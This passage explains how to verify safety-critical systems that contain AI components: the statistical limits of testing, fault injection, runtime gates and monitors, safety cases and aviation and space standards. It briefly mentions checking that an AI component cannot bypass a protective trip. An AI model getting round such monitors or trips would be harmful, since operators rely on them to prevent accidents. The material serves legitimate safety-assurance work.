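The Remote Agent had gone through more than 300 hours of system-level tests without the deadlock occurring. For 300 hours, the upper bound is 0.01 failures per hour, and at that rate a two-day experiment has a 38 percent chance of failing. The tests therefore could not have ruled out a serious risk even if they had matched flight conditions exactly. They did not match those conditions because the testers had not anticipated the timing that caused the deadlock.

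A common target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once shortens this to about 340 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers change the software to fix it, they have to start again.

Testing can verify less demanding targets. To show that the vessel's trip fails in no more than 1 of 1,000 demands, technicians need about 3,000 successful trips in a row. If they feed a false pressure signal into the logic once a minute, they finish in 50 hours. These tests cover the logic and the switch but not the sensor, and they reveal little about faults that develop while the equipment stands idle for years.

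Feeding in a false signal is an example of fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a fault. They might freeze the vessel's pressure reading at 5.9 bar or make the AI component demand full power. Fault injection lets testers produce rare events repeatedly, but it can't establish how often those events occur in operation, and it covers only the faults someone thought of.

Simulation speeds up testing, and hardware-in-the-loop tests make it more realistic by connecting the real computer, and often other real parts, to simulated equipment. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the Remote Agent team combined the two. They ran hundreds of test variations on simple simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time. They ran only the most important variations on flight hardware, where ten tests took four weeks.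 They injected faults such as a camera switch stuck on and a thruster valve stuck closed.

They report more than 800 bugs found and fixed in six months on the simple simulators. Havelund and colleagues report only 100 to 200 in 18 months, so the two totals probably cover different things. The hardware tests found other problems, such as operating-system functions that were missing or behaved differently on the flight computer.

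Choosing tests well can matter more than running many of them. The team first tested the planner with combinations that covered every pair of parameter values. These tests missed failures that depended on three values at once, and the team had assumed that the probe needed at most 20 minutes to turn, although some turns took over an hour. The team later worked out 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. These tests revealed two new bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan in time for about 0.5 percent of starting times. The team prepared a procedure for that case.

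*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) automates a similar idea for a drone that taxis along a runway using a camera and a neural network. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so the software uses earlier results to choose the next test, favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This saves time, but the 3/n formula doesn't apply because the tests are no longer a random sample.

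### Situations that look alike to the sensors

Proofs and tests cannot rescue a gate whose sensors don't provide the information it needs. Wan and colleagues prove a bound on what any gate can achieve. Suppose a command is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Then:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

ᾱ is the highest accepted probability that, in the unsafe situation, the gate's permitted set contains an unsafe command. β is the highest accepted probability that the gate refuses the command in the safe situation. δ measures how well the gate's data separate the two situations. It is the largest difference, over all possible patterns in the data, between the probabilities of that pattern in the two situations. It is 0 if the data look the same in both and 1 if they never overlap.

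In the safe situation, the gate permits the command with probability at least 1 − β. In the unsafe situation, this probability is at most δ lower, so it is at least 1 − β − δ. It also may not exceed ᾱ, so 1 − β − δ ≤ ᾱ, and rearranging this inequality proves the bound.

For the spacecraft moving at 0.5 m/s, coasting for 10 seconds is safe at 18 metres from the station but unsafe at 17, because the backup needs 17.5 metres. Suppose the gate gets one distance reading with normally distributed errors, and engineers accept an ᾱ of 1 percent.

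| Standard error of the reading | δ | Safe coasts refused at 18 m, by the bound | Refused by the best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.08 | at least 91% | 98% |
| 1 m | 0.38 | at least 61% | 91% |
| 0.5 m | 0.68 | at least 31% | 63% |
| 0.25 m | 0.95 | at least 4% | 5% |

The last column follows from the error distribution and is stricter than the bound, which holds for any kind of sensor. If the errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings with an error of 5 metres each is as accurate as one reading with an error of 0.5 metres. Averaging does not correct a sensor that always reads a metre too high.

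The worst case is δ = 0, which occurs when a fitter has opened a pipe on the vessel and no sensor detects it. The data are then the same as on any other day. If a gate relies on these data and permits heating on 99 percent of ordinary days, it will also permit heating on 99 percent of the days when a fitter is at work, however intelligent the gate is.

Wan and colleagues stress that such systems can still be safe. The plant can rule out the dangerous situation beforehand, for example by making fitters lock the heater's switch open before they touch a pipe. The gate can permit only commands that are safe in both situations, or hand control to the backup. Engineers can also add a sensor, which raises δ. The theorem shows only that better software cannot resolve an ambiguity at run time if the data leave it open.

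### A safety case for the 8-bar trip

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vessel, the claim could be that heating by the AI component will burst the vessel no more than once in 1,000 years. A short case has five premises:

| Premise | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The walls withstand 10 bar | Pressure test and yearly inspection | Corrosion between inspections |
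| Once the heat is off at 8 bar, the pressure stays below 10 | Calculation and tests with the usual liquids | A liquid that reacts and heats itself |
| The trip fails in no more than 1 of 1,000 demands | Component failure rates and yearly tests | A fault shared with the AI component |
| The AI component cannot change or bypass the trip | Inspection of cables and attempts to write to it | A temporary connection that someone forgets to remove |
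| The AI component needs the trip no more than once a year | Operating records | A new version that makes more mistakes |

If all five hold, the expected rate is one accident in 1,000 years.

The weakest premise is that the pressure stays below 10 bar once the heat is off. The tests support it only for liquids that someone has tried, and no part of the trip checks what is in the vessel. Suppose the plant runs 200 batches a year and 1 in 10,000 contains a liquid that reacts violently enough to burst the vessel. That would cause 0.02 accidents a year, 20 times as many as failures of the trip cause. A relief valve large enough for the reaction would lower this figure, as would checking each liquid before it enters the vessel, but a better trip would not.

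A safety case can also mislead, because whoever writes it usually wants the system approved. It helps to have someone else look for ways each premise could be false. The last column of the table is a start, but the people who write a case rarely think of everything.

### What the aviation and space standards ask for

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with complex functions, bases assurance on the parts around the AI component. As He and Schumann describe it, the standard treats the component's output as unassured even when its inputs are trustworthy. It therefore calls for an assured fallback and a separately certified run-time monitor made of traditional software.

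The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants evidence about the component itself. Its 2021 guidelines, which dealt with AI that assists people, include objectives listed by He and Schumann. Applicants should record the range of inputs the system is meant for, check that the training data are correctly labelled, test the trained model and give numerical guarantees of how well it will perform on new data. They should then determine whether any remaining gaps require a further safeguard, such as a monitor. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI for comment. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

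The guarantee on new data is the hardest of these objectives to meet, because a good test score is weak evidence of performance in conditions missing from the test data. In He and Schumann's taxiing example, one hand-made training set contained only normal drives down the runway, and none where the aircraft entered from the middle.

The European space standards (ECSS) sort software into four categories by the consequences of failure, from A for catastrophic to D for minor, and call for independent verification in the most critical ones. If a reliable monitor stands between an AI component and the thrusters, engineers can argue that the component belongs in a lower category, but the monitor must then meet the stricter category's requirements. The machine-learning handbook that ECSS published in 2024 contains guidance, not requirements.

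### What to verify again after an update

Wan and colleagues show that the safety argument for a gate can still hold after the AI component is replaced, but only if the state estimates, the calculation of permitted commands and the backup stay the same and remain valid for any component. Even then, a new component could invalidate the vessel's safety case, because the last premise of that case limits how often the AI component may need the trip.

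| Change | What engineers have to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI component | Its connections and permissions, its computing load, how often the protections act, and any error estimates based on the old version's operation |
| Smaller or rounded version of the same network | The same points, and every proof about the network itself |
| New sensor, weaker thruster or heavier craft | The recoverable states and all margins |
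| New monitor or gate software | The proofs and tests of the mechanism |
| New task or surroundings | The list of hazards and the limits |

It is easy to overlook that an error estimate may not hold after a component is replaced. Suppose engineers measured the accuracy of the spacecraft's distance sensor while the old component flew it, always with the Sun behind the craft. A new component that approaches from the other side may blind the sensor, and the old estimate would no longer apply. Similarly, the monitor from He and Schumann chooses between two neural networks using rules derived from tests of those particular networks, so engineers who replace either network must repeat the tests.

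Repeating all the tests after each change may be impractical. As the Remote Agent's flight approached, a board reviewed every proposed correction, because each one altered software that had already passed several rounds of testing. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and restrict the experiment so that the bug would not appear.

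The team faced the same choice after the deadlock. They quickly prepared a patch and tested it overnight together with a new six-hour experiment. The Deep Space 1 project approved the experiment but not the patch, because the patch needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case it did, and the probe flew the rest of the experiment with the error still in its software.
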